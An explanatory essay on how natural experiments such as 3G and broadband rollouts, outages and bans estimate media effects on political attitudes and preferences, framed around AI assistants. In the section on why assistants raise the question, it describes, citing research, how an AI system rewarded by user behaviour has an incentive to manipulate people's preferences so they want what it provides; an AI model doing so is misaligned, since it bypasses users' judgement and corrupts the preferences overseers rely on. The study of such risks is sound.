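# Natural experiments on media technology and preference change, and what they imply for AI assistants

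## Preferences, attitudes and natural experiments: the basic terms

A natural experiment is an event outside a researcher's control that changes some people's exposure to something for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Economists and political scientists use such events to find out whether television, the internet and social media change people's politics. In a typical case, one region gets fast mobile internet years before its neighbour, and approval of the government falls there first. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, found this pattern in surveys from 116 countries. An average-sized expansion of coverage over a decade lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from 51%.

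That fall in the survey answers could reflect either of two very different effects of the medium. People may have learned that their ministers took bribes, or they may have known this all along and come to object to it more.

### Belief, preference, attitude and behaviour

A belief is something a person holds to be true. Ana, a voter in the region with the early signal, might believe that the governing party is probably honest. A preference is how she ranks outcomes or options. She would rather have an honest government than a corrupt one, and would rather avoid upheaval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which distinguishes them from views on matters of fact and from verdicts on a single thing. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation that Ana reports in a survey, such as her approval of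 the government. Behaviour is what she does, such as voting, staying at home or joining a march.

A person's attitudes and votes can change while her preferences stay the same. Suppose Ana values an honest government at 10 and a corrupt one at 0, whichever party leads it, and values the disruption of changing government at −2. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the governing party is honest and a 60% chance that the opposition is. Keeping the government is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, and replacing it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, so she tells a pollster that she approves of the government, and she votes for it. Then she watches a well-documented film about a minister's villas, and her estimate for the governing party drops from 80% to 30%. Keeping the government is now worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, while replacing it is still worth 4. Her survey answer and her vote both change, but she still values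 honesty, corruption and disruption as she did before.

Now suppose that Ana never sees the film. Instead, she spends months watching clips on her phone that make upheaval look thrilling, and she comes to value a change of government at 5 for its own sake, where she used to count it as a cost. Her beliefs don't change. Replacing the government is now worth 6 + 5 = 11 to her, against 8 for keeping it, so she votes for the opposition and tells the pollster that she disapproves. Someone who sees only her poll answer and her vote can't tell this case from the one in which she saw the film.

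In everyday speech, both Anas have changed their preferences, since both now favour the opposition. The Ana who watched the film has changed only a derived preference, which follows from what she wants together with what she believes. The Ana with a new taste for upheaval has changed a fundamental preference, which doesn't derive from any other preference. The debate about media is concerned with changes in fundamental preferences. Some economists have tried to explain every apparent change of taste as a response to new information or new circumstances. They can often make such an explanation fit, but that doesn't show it is true. Evidence that someone has learned something also doesn't rule out a change in their fundamental preferences. Footage of police beating a protester may teach Ana a fact and also make her care less about public order.

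Attitudes and behaviour can also be misleading evidence of preferences. If Ana loses faith in all politicians equally, her approval of the government falls, but she still ranks the parties in the same order. A party's vote share can fall because some of its supporters stay at home, even if none of them switch to another party. Guriev and colleagues note that lower turnout explains part of the shift in European vote shares that followed mobile internet.

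Economists have largely not adopted Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. One difficulty is that choices reflect mistakes as well as wishes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that an observer cannot recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour without adding normative assumptions. If Ana votes for a party that will close her local clinic, she may not mind losing it, or she may not have read the manifesto. Asking her directly is not fully reliable either, because people do not always report their preferences honestly and the wording of a question can affect the answer.

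### Preference change and preference manipulation

People's fundamental preferences change as they grow older, have children or move abroad, and usually nobody objects. Preference manipulation is the narrower case of changing someone's preferences by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, rather than by informing or openly persuading them. Franklin and colleagues draw a similar line between permissible change and manipulation, and add that people have preferences about how their own preferences form. For example, someone may be glad to acquire a taste for opera through practice but appalled to acquire one for gambling through an app designed to hook them.

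Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of the proposals under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and finds problems with all of them. An influential version of the bypassing view holds that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits a news feed that somebody has tuned without telling its readers, but nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard for the target to miss, and people commonly call them manipulative. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define these terms, accepts covertness as a reasonable proxy, arguing that more covertness will on average produce more manipulation, but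 warns that the proxy sometimes backfires.

The phrase "bypass or exploit" covers both influence that never reaches a person's deliberation and influence that works through deliberation by playing on a weakness. But the working definition is narrower than ordinary usage in that it excludes influence that changes only beliefs. If a campaigner uses forged documents to convince Ana that the opposition leader is a thief, the campaigner has manipulated her in the ordinary sense, but has changed her beliefs and not her ranking of outcomes. This is deception rather than preference manipulation, although it may do more harm than any change of taste.

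The definition also concerns the means of influence and not the intentions behind it, which matters when software does the influencing. An algorithm might test many versions of a website and keep whichever wins the most votes for a candidate. It could settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether such an algorithm manipulates, manipulates only in a looser sense, or passes on the carelessness of its designers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) splits the problem into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Data on who had access to a medium and how they voted provide evidence of its effects but almost no evidence of how it influenced people, so distinguishing manipulation from other influence requires different tests.

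### The missing counterfactual

Even the simple claim that mobile internet lowered Ana's approval of the government is hard to check. Researchers would have to compare Ana with the signal to Ana on the same day without it, but they can observe only one of the two. The unobserved case is called the counterfactual, and the impossibility of observing it is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, illustrate the problem with an America in which the car never became the main means of transport. Nobody can observe that country, just as nobody can observe how politics would have unfolded without Facebook or Twitter.

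The obvious substitute is to compare people who use a medium with people who do not. Imagine a town of 100 adults in which nobody's politics ever change. Sixty of them trust the government and forty do not. News on the phone appeals more to the distrustful, so thirty of the forty take it up, against fifteen of the sixty. Of the 45 users, 15 trust the government, which is 33%. Of the 55 non-users, 45 do, which is 82%. A survey would find a gap of almost 50 points, and the phone would have caused none of it. In general:

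Gap between users and non-users = effect on the users + gap that would have existed anyway

A survey of users and non-users gives the total on the left and no way of dividing it.

In politics, the gap that would have existed anyway is rarely small, because people choose their media. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) survey evidence going back to American campaign studies of the 1940s and 1950s, and conclude that most voters meet mainly messages that match what they already believe. Readers also strongly prefer news with their own slant. A similar problem can badly distort estimates of advertising's effect. Studies that correlate advertising with sales often find large effects, but the marketing experiments in the same survey offer little support for a consistent one. This is probably partly because firms advertise most when they expect to sell most, though many of the experiments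 were not strict about random assignment.

Self-selection can hide a real effect as well as create the appearance of one. An argument for voting Republican that reaches only committed Republicans converts no one, however good it is, though it may lead some of them to vote who otherwise wouldn't. A weak effect on a medium's usual audience is therefore poor evidence of how the same content would affect people who normally avoid that medium.

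Comparing Ana's region before and after the signal arrived does not solve the problem either, since a recession may arrive in the same year. A natural experiment instead compares her region with a neighbouring one that lacks the signal for reasons unrelated to its politics. The neighbour is a better stand-in for Ana's region without the signal, which nobody can observe. The comparison covers everyone in both regions, including people who never open a news site, so individual choices about what to watch no longer create the difference. The result is an average over the population, not the effect on Ana herself. It also depends on why the signal arrived early. If the phone company built first in rich cities whose voters were already turning against the government, the neighbour is a bad stand-in and the estimate is wrong.

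A randomized experiment removes that worry by assigning people to groups at random. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue, however, that experiments on individual users over a few weeks cannot reliably show what a medium does to a society over years, partly because participants still influence and hear from people outside the experiment. Rollouts, outages and bans are appealing largely because they change access for whole populations at once.

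Even with a good stand-in, we can't tell the two Anas apart. A flawless study of an internet rollout's effect on approval of the government could establish that the internet lowered approval, but not whether it informed voters or changed what they want. To show that a medium changed preferences, researchers have to establish both that it had an effect and that the effect was on preferences rather than information. Most studies of media were designed to establish the first.

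### Why AI assistants raise the question

An AI assistant is a conversational system that answers questions, gives advice and performs tasks. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. OpenAI, which makes the best-known assistant, ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure can count a person with several accounts or devices more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed out in December 2026. Even so, the total number of people who use ChatGPT or a rival assistant very probably exceeds a billion. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

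The half of American adults who do not use AI cannot simply serve as the comparison group. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026), a Pew report, finds that both use of AI and opinions about it vary with age, and that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society. A difference in politics between users and non-users could therefore be a difference between generations. ChatGPT's user base has also become more global and more diverse, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so comparing this year's users with those of two years ago partly means comparing different kinds of people.

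Assistants may also reach people whom political media never did. Someone who opens one for help with a tax form can then ask it about a candidate, without ever having chosen a partisan channel. If they do, the old finding that persuasion mostly reaches the already persuaded may not hold for assistants.

Another reason for concern is how developers judge these systems. One prominent proposal for making AI safe is to have it satisfy human preferences, but Franklin and colleagues argue that this is futile unless its advocates acknowledge that AI can change those preferences. A system that can shift what people want could satisfy them by making them want what it already provides. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that a system will often have an incentive to change people if it can influence them with little effort and its reward depends on what they do. Whether today's assistants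 have that much influence is an empirical question. Earlier media offer decades of evidence from times when access changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's politics, and the question is what those changes reveal about how to measure and limit an assistant's influence on preferences.

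## How a change in access becomes an estimate of an effect

Suppose that a phone company brings fast mobile internet to half the towns in Ana's country this year and leaves the other half for later. Before the masts go up, 50% of adults in both groups of towns approve of the government. A year later, approval is 44% in the connected towns and 47% in the rest. The internet can't account for the whole 6-point fall in the connected towns, because approval also fell by 3 points in towns without a signal. Perhaps food prices rose everywhere. Difference-in-differences removes the shared part by subtracting one change from the other:

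Effect = (44 − 50) − (47 − 50) = −6 − (−3) = −3 points

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this arguably the most popular design for estimating effects without a true experiment.

The −3 is an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of having access, whether or not people's use changed. It applies only to the towns that got the signal. The towns still waiting may be older or poorer, and the same mast might have a different effect there.

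### Parallel trends

The subtraction gives the right answer only if approval in the connected towns would have fallen by the same 3 points without the internet. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two groups can start at different levels, as long as the gap between them would have stayed constant without the internet. The company can therefore build first in cities that have always disliked the government, because a constant dislike cancels out in the subtraction, but a growing dislike would distort the estimate.

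Researchers also have to assume that nobody reacted before the signal arrived. If ministers gained support in the chosen towns by announcing the masts a year ahead, the starting figure of 50% already includes that gain, and part of the later fall is the gain fading.

Trends that are parallel in percentage points are generally not parallel in proportions. Suppose approval falls from 60% to 54% in the connected towns and from 40% to 36% elsewhere. The drop is 6 points in the connected towns and 4 in the others, so the internet seems to have lowered approval by 2 points. But both groups lost a tenth of their approvers, which suggests the internet had no effect. These four numbers are not enough to determine which reading is right. The problem is smaller when the groups start with similar approval rates, which is one reason to prefer similar neighbours as a comparison.

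Researchers can't check this assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened to the connected towns without the connection, so they look at earlier years. In an event study, they calculate the difference-in-differences for each year before and after connection, using the last year before it as the baseline, and plot the results. If the two groups had been moving together, the estimates for the earlier years will be close to zero. If the connected towns had already been losing a point a year relative to the others, about 1 point of the 3-point drop would probably have happened without the connection.

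Parallel trends in connected and unconnected places before the signal arrived are weaker evidence of an effect than they look, because something else may have started in the same year. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Someone relying only on the earlier parallel trend could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs make boys taller.

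The check also often misses drifts large enough to produce false effects. Suppose the internet has no effect, but the connected towns are drifting away from the others at a steady rate. If the estimates are equally noisy in every year, the drift is as likely to look significant in the year before connection as in the year after. So a drift that the check detects half the time will also produce a false effect half the time, while a standard test should produce one only 5% of the time. In simulations based on papers from three leading economics journals, Roth found that drifts this hard to detect often created biases at least as large as the estimated effects.

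Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail check with a range. They assume that the trends diverged after connection by no more than some multiple of the largest divergence before it. Suppose the estimated effect in the first year is −3 points and the largest earlier divergence was 1 point. If the later divergence was no bigger, the true effect lies between −4 and −2. If it could have been twice as big, the range is −5 to −1, and if three times as big, −6 to 0. The breakdown value is the multiple at which the range first includes zero, here 3. Real ranges are wider because researchers have only noisy estimates of both the effect and the earlier divergence.

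Whether 3 is reassuring depends on the year. In a stable period, it would be strange for the trends to diverge three times as far as they ever had before. But a divergence that large would be quite possible if the masts went up at the start of the worst recession in decades and the connected towns depended on exports.

### When places connect in different years

Technologies usually reach different regions in different years. This staggered rollout gives researchers more comparisons, but some of them are misleading. In the invented figures below, the internet lowers approval by 2 points in the year a region connects and by another 2 points each year after that, and nothing else affects approval.

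| Year | East (connects in 2010) | West (connects in 2012) | East minus West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2010 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 2011 | 46 | 50 | −4 |
| 2012 | 44 | 48 | −4 |
| 2013 | 42 | 46 | −4 |
| 2014 | 40 | 44 | −4 |
| 2015 | 38 | 42 | −4 |

In 2010, West is a good control for East, and the comparison gives the correct effect of −2. When West connects in 2012, a researcher who uses East as the control finds that West fell from 50 to 48 and East from 46 to 44, so the estimated effect on West is −2 − (−2) = 0. This estimate is wrong because the internet was still lowering approval in East, so East's change doesn't show how approval in West would have changed without the internet. Economists call using an already connected region as the control a forbidden comparison.

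For years, most researchers included such comparisons without noticing. They typically used a two-way fixed effects regression, which allows each region its own level and each year its own nationwide shock, and estimates a single number for the effect. With two regions, that number is the difference between two average gaps. In the two years when only East had the signal, the average gap was −3. In the other five years, when both regions or neither had it, the average gap was (0 − 4 − 4 − 4 − 4) / 5 = −3.2. The estimate is −3 − (−3.2) = +0.2. The internet appears to have raised approval slightly, although it lowered approval in both regions in every year after they connected, by 6.2 points on average.

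Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression's result is a weighted average of all the two-group, two-period comparisons in the data. Researchers can use this decomposition to see how much weight falls on the forbidden comparisons. These comparisons don't bias the result if the effect differs between regions but stays constant over time within each. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls constancy over time often implausible. It is especially doubtful for media, because people take time to find new sources and politicians take time to adapt to them.

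In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), Callaway and Sant'Anna fix this problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of regions in each year, using only regions still unconnected that year as controls. Researchers then average these effects with weights they choose, for example by years since connection. For East, this method gives correct estimates of −2 in 2010 and −4 in 2011, but no estimate from 2012 onwards, because no unconnected region is left. If a third region had stayed offline at 50 throughout, the method would also recover East's −12 and West's −8 in 2015.

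Event studies also have this problem. In *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), Sun and Abraham showed that when early and late adopters respond differently, the estimate for two years after connection can pick up effects from other years. Estimates for the years before connection can also differ from zero even when the trends were parallel, which makes the usual check on the design unreliable. Their estimator uses only regions that never connect as controls, or the last regions to connect if every region eventually does.

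Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess propose another correction, which uses data from unconnected regions and years to predict what approval would have been without the signal. It averages over all the years before connection, while Callaway and Sant'Anna use only the last one. This often makes the estimate more precise, but a slow drift between the regions then biases it more. In the experience of Roth and colleagues, the newer methods typically give similar estimates.

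Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 staggered difference-in-differences analyses from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The old and new estimates had a correlation of about 0.9. Depending on the new method, between 12.0% and 14.9% of estimates changed sign, but many of those were close to zero or noisy. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise on 40 papers from business journals and found that a larger share of estimates, 18.0% to 25.1%, changed sign.

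So an older study of an internet rollout is probably not wrong just because it used the old regression. But Proserpio found that the disagreements were partly concentrated in studies where every unit was eventually treated, as happens when a media technology succeeds. Long studies of the internet therefore deserve more suspicion on this point than the average economics study.

### From access to use

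A mast changes nothing for someone who leaves their phone in a drawer. Suppose that connection raised the share of adults who follow the news on their phones by 30 percentage points. In a connected town of 100 adults, 30 people became users because of the mast, and three fewer people approve of the government than would have otherwise. If all the change happened among those 30, approval among them fell by three in thirty:

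Complier effect = effect of access on approval / effect of access on use = −3 / 0.30 = −10 points

Compliers are the people whose use changed because their access changed. The estimate leaves out always-takers, who would have found a way online without the mast, and never-takers, who don't use the internet even when they can. It may not predict the effect on either group well. A government deciding whether to subsidise masts needs the −3, while someone who wants to know how strongly the medium affects people who start using it when they get access needs the −10.

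The division treats the mast as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only by changing exposure (a condition called the exclusion restriction). If the mast also brought jobs that raised approval by 1 point, phone news must have lowered it by 4 points to leave a net fall of 3, and the complier effect is −13. Small violations bias the estimate more when access barely changes use. If the mast had raised use by only 3 points, a 1-point error in the numerator would shift the estimate by 33 points. The calculation also assumes monotonicity, which means that the mast didn't make anyone give up phone news.

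Combining this division with difference-in-differences creates further difficulties when some people were online from the start. Picchetti (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, identifies three sources of error. The first is a failure of parallel trends among people who are offline. The second is a change in the effect on always-takers. The third is people who start using the internet that year regardless of the mast, if the internet affects them differently from the compliers. To illustrate the second, suppose online news turns more hostile during the year and lowers approval of the government by 5 points among everyone who already used it. If these people made up 40% of the connected towns and 20% of the others, approval would fall by 2 points in the connected towns and by 1 point elsewhere. The estimate would include the extra 1-point fall as an effect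 of the mast, adding −1 / 0.30 = −3.3 points to the complier effect.

All three errors disappear if a lottery decides which towns get a mast. Without a lottery, the errors can still cancel out, but researchers seldom have reason to expect that. Researchers can partly fix the always-taker problem by using surveys to identify people who were online beforehand and, as Picchetti shows, dropping them from the comparison.

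When a company picks its towns for commercial reasons, researchers often look for an instrument that the company didn't choose, such as a ridge that blocks the signal to some villages. If phone news use is 30 points lower behind the ridge and approval is 3 points higher, the same division gives an estimated effect of 3 / −0.30 = −10 points. But a ridge can also block television, or keep villages poor and dependent on farm subsidies, and each of these could affect approval independently of phones. No statistical test can rule out every such route, but researchers can check whether the villages behind the ridge voted differently before mobile internet existed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that rollout instruments work only for a limited time, because access stops varying once everyone has the technology.

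### When everyone's access changes on the same day

When a government blocks a social network nationwide, there are no unaffected towns to use as a comparison. One option is an interrupted time series, which uses the country's own past as the control. Suppose approval has been falling by half a point a week and stands at 45% on the day of the ban. The trend predicts 43% four weeks later. If polls then find 46%, the estimated effect of the ban is +3 points.

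This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the change in access and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. Governments often block networks during protests or elections, which have effects of their own. Accidental outages are less prone to this problem because nobody chose their timing. Daily or hourly data help too, since few other causes would begin at the moment the service failed, but a window of a few hours captures only immediate reactions. Researchers can also run the same calculation on dates when nothing happened. If it often yields "effects" of 3 points, a result of that size for the ban is weak evidence that the ban had an effect.

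Adding other countries turns the design back into difference-in-differences. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) did this by comparing programmers in Italy, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023, with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. This comparison protects against shocks that all the countries share, but not against a shock confined to the country with the ban. Including more Italians wouldn't solve this, because a shock that hits a whole region doesn't average out across its residents, as Roth and colleagues note.

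When one country imposes a ban, a permutation test can check whether the change that followed could be due to chance. The researcher pretends that each of 19 other countries had imposed the ban and calculates 19 false effects. If the ban had no effect and each of the 20 countries was equally likely to impose it, the chance that the real estimate would be larger than all the false ones is 1 in 20. With fewer than 19 comparison countries, the result can't meet the usual 5% standard by this test, however large the change.

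### Spillovers

The calculations so far assume that one town's signal affects no one in another town. But Ana phones her cousin in an unconnected town and tells him about the minister's villas. Suppose approval would have fallen to 48% everywhere if the country had no internet, and news passed on this way lowered it by another point, to 47%, in the unconnected towns. The true effect in the connected towns is then 44 − 48 = −4 points, but comparing them with the unconnected towns still gives 44 − 47 = −3, which understates the effect by a quarter.

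Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an extreme version with a power grid. Engineers raise demand at some substations but not others, and the extra load blacks out the entire network. Because both groups lose power, comparing them suggests that demand has no effect on blackouts.

Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If protests organised online in the connected towns frighten people in the unconnected towns into supporting the government, approval there is higher than it would have been, and the gap between the two groups overstates the internet's effect on the people who got it.

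Talk within a town can also bias the estimate of the complier effect. Of the three people in 100 who stopped approving, perhaps one was a new user and the other two heard the story from users. The intention-to-treat effect of −3 points is still correct for the town as a whole. But the effect on the users themselves is one in thirty, or −3.3 points, while dividing −3 by 0.30 gives −10, which is three times too large. Gossip between towns biases the same estimate towards zero. A researcher who uses an instrument therefore can't assume that spillovers lead to an underestimate.

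In a staggered rollout, regions that don't yet have a signal often border regions that do. The two are therefore similar, but the signal's effects can easily spread across the border, for example by word of mouth. Distant regions are less exposed to this spillover, but their trends are less likely to be parallel. Researchers can drop the towns along the border and check whether the estimate changes.

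An interrupted time series for a whole country has no control group that could be contaminated. Its estimate includes everything that spread from users to non-users within the country. This suits questions about society as a whole, but researchers cannot separate the effect on users from the effect on non-users. Contamination becomes a problem again once they add other countries as controls. For example, a ban that silences popular writers also affects their readers in those countries.

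### First arrival, more use and sudden withdrawal

The designs differ in the change they measure as well as in their assumptions. When a medium first arrives, its effect over several years includes new habits, new networks of contacts and changes in how politicians campaign. When people who already have the medium spend more time on it, as many did in lockdown, the study measures the effect of the extra hours, and a fifth hour a day may do much less than the first. When access is suddenly withdrawn, the study measures what changes when people stop an established habit.

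Taking a technology away may not reveal effects that built up while people used it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to give it up for a week. They would remain about as fluent as before, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, someone whose politics shifted over ten years on a social network may keep those views during a six-hour outage. People may also keep using a technology after it is blocked. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians got around the ChatGPT ban with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, so a comparison of countries understates the effect on people who stopped.

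| Design | What it identifies | For whom | Main assumption | Likely bias from spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, one connection date | First arrival | Everyone in the connected places | Parallel trends and no early reaction | Towards zero if the controls hear the same news; away from zero if they react against it |
| Staggered rollout with clean controls | First arrival, by years since connection | Everyone in the places that connect while controls remain | Parallel trends between early, late and never-connected places | The same, and often worse as more neighbours connect |
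| Instrumental variable | First arrival or more use, depending on what the instrument changes | Compliers | The instrument affects the outcome only through use | Inflated by talk within a place, shrunk by talk between places |
| Interrupted time series | More use in a lockdown; sudden withdrawal in an outage or ban | The whole population | The old trend would have continued and nothing else changed that day | Includes domestic spillovers and can't separate them |
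| Difference-in-differences around a national ban | Sudden withdrawal of access | Everyone in the country with the ban, including those who evade it | Parallel trends between countries, with only one country treated | Either direction if the ban changes what people abroad see |

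## Staggered rollouts of broadband and mobile internet

Phone companies built 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing and video, region by region over more than a decade. Mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide rose from 4 per 100 people in 2007 to 70 in 2018. Guriev and colleagues combined yearly maps of 3G coverage with the Gallup World Poll, a survey that includes the same questions about government in most countries. Their data cover 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. They used difference-in-differences to compare regions where coverage grew quickly with regions where it grew slowly.

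### 3G and approval of governments

Taking a region from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. The average region gained 39 points of coverage over the decade, so the average fall was 2.5 points (6.3 × 0.39). In rural areas the fall was 3.5 points. The share of people who thought corruption was not widespread in their government fell by 1.4 points, from about 22%. Guriev and colleagues also combined four questions, on the government, the courts, the honesty of elections and corruption, into one index of approval. A decade of 3G expansion lowered this index as much as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

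The effect was twice as large among people without internet at home as among people who had it. But approval fell in both groups, so 3G did more than bring new people online. People who already had internet at home probably spent more time online once they also had it on their phones, and a larger share of that time on social media. There was no effect among people with a university-level education.

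The weakest assumption is that phone companies didn't build first where governments were about to lose support. Guriev and colleagues checked this by testing whether next year's coverage predicted this year's approval, and within countries it did not. They also looked at 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points in a single year. Approval was flat before the jump and fell straight after it, and an estimator that avoids the staggered-timing bias gave similar results. However, the check could reliably detect only a prior decline in approval of about 1.9 points a year or more, which is half the size of the estimated effect. A slightly slower decline over two years could therefore account for nearly all of the effect.

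Other comparisons make such a drift less likely. The older 2G networks carried calls and texts but almost no internet, and their arrival was associated with, if anything, slightly higher approval. If phone companies had built networks where people were already discontented, or if new masts annoyed people, approval should have fallen with 2G as it did with 3G. 3G also didn't change people's satisfaction with their own lives or their confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves.

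Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrumental variable. Lightning damages masts and so slows the building of networks, especially in poorer countries, where companies have less protective equipment. In those countries, full coverage lowers the approval index by an estimated 33 points out of 100 when lightning is used as the instrument, and by 12 points in the ordinary comparison. The larger figure would require 3G to have changed the minds of about 115% of the people it reached and could still persuade. Guriev and colleagues argue that this is possible because each connected phone reaches several people. They have some evidence from Russia, where 9.6% of people who had never used the internet had seen or heard about a film on the prime minister's corruption two weeks after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted it on YouTube. But lightning-prone regions could also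 have lost faith in their governments for other reasons, such as a bad decade for tropical farming, which would inflate the estimate too, so the ordinary comparison is the safer guide to the size of the effect.

In countries that censored the internet, 3G brought more households online but did not change approval of the government. Approval fell most where the internet was free and the government controlled newspapers and television. It rose in the eight least corrupt countries, which include Denmark, Japan and the United Kingdom. Adding the next five countries in the corruption ranking does not change that result, but adding the United States, which ranks fourteenth, reduces the effect to zero.

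These contrasts are less secure than the average effect. The rollout gives reason to think that the timing of coverage was unrelated to politics, but countries don't adopt censorship at random. Governments that censor the internet may also be better at keeping their supporters in other ways. Guriev and colleagues found no link between internet censorship and the education or former occupations of the political elite, which rules out one version of this explanation.

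### Votes for populists in Europe

Guriev and colleagues also tested whether lower approval led to fewer votes for governments, using 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries between 2007 and 2018. In the average district, mobile internet coverage rose from 37% to 90% of the population over a decade. This rise reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of 30%. Populist parties, which claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite, gained 6.1 points on an average of 26%. Populists on both the right and the left gained votes, but Green parties and the rest of the non-populist opposition did not. Populists who were already in power lost votes, as other governing parties did.

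A 2-point fall in turnout accounts for part of these shifts. But populists also gained 2.5 points as a share of all registered voters, including those who did not vote. Abstention alone can't produce that gain, so some people must have switched to populists or voted for them instead of abstaining.

The European election estimates, in which governments lost a sixth of their vote, fit awkwardly with the Gallup survey. When Guriev and colleagues split the survey data by continent, 3G had essentially no average effect on approval in Europe, where approval fell only among rural residents. Voters may have changed parties while keeping their confidence in national institutions, or the rural fall may have been enough to move elections. The election estimates may also reflect something besides 3G. Lightning does not predict coverage in Europe, so it can't serve as an instrument there, and the average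 district appears in only about three elections. The comparison also draws partly on differences between countries, in years when Europe went through a banking crisis, a debt crisis and a large inflow of refugees. If a country suffered badly while its network was growing quickly, 3G would look responsible for the government's losses. Guriev and colleagues accept that populist messages may have begun to resonate at the same time as 3G spread, though they also suggest that simple messages spread more easily on social media.

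Manacorda, Tabellini and Tesei (2022), in *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics*, used finer-grained data, with election results and mobile coverage for more than 80,000 European municipalities between 2007 and 2017. They studied communitarian parties, which put the nation, tradition and loyalty to one's own group above universal principles. Mobile internet raised support for these parties and for right-wing populists, mainly in poorer areas. In surveys, it also increased nationalism and dislike of immigrants. This finding is more specific than the finding that 3G hurts incumbents, and more worrying as a sign of preference change, because learning that ministers are corrupt gives a voter no reason to like immigrants less. The small units help because neighbouring municipalities share most of their circumstances. But phone companies still chose where to put their masts, and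 poor areas also had the most reason to turn against mainstream parties in those years.

### Turnout in Germany, Britain and Italy

Ten years earlier, fixed broadband in Germany had slightly lowered turnout but had not systematically helped any party, including populist ones, according to *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich 2014). *E-lections* exploited an accident of the old telephone network. DSL, the first widespread form of broadband, runs over copper phone lines, and its signal weakens with distance. Villages slightly too far from their telephone exchange therefore had to wait for broadband, and engineers had chosen the exchange sites long before the internet.

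Falck and colleagues' design works only if distance from the telephone exchange affects voting solely through broadband. Distant villages could also be losing jobs and young people faster than other villages, which might itself lower turnout. To check for this, they ran the same comparison on elections held before the internet, and these placebo tests supported their result.

Falck and colleagues argue that turnout fell because people with broadband watched less television and consumed more entertainment, and so came across less political news. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued instead that the internet crowded out national newspapers but not local ones, which would explain why national and local elections responded differently. The evidence that turnout fell is stronger than the evidence about which medium the internet displaced. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) found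 that broadband also reduced turnout in local elections in the United Kingdom in the years before social media.

Displacement is easy to put in numbers:

Change in political content = new hours online × political share of those hours − lost hours of old media × political share of those hours

Suppose a household gets broadband, spends 15 hours a week online and gives up 10 hours of television, a fifth of which was news. It loses 2 hours of news. If politics makes up 5% of its time online, it gains 0.75 hours there, so its total exposure to news and politics falls by 1.25 hours a week. If social media later raises the political share to 20%, the household sees 3 hours of politics online, and its total is 1 hour higher than before broadband. The effect of the same broadband connection on turnout could easily change sign as a result.

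Something like this seems to have happened in Italy. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) followed Italian municipalities through several elections, again using distance from the main telephone exchanges to predict when broadband arrived. At first, broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections and favoured no party, as in Germany. After 2008 the pattern reversed. Supporters of the comedian Beppe Grillo organised online, and their populist Five Star Movement entered the 2013 election. Broadband raised its vote, and the earlier loss of turnout largely disappeared. Later survey research by Schaub and Morisi, cited by Guriev and colleagues, also linked broadband to support for Five Star in 2013 and for the populist Alternative for Germany in 2017.

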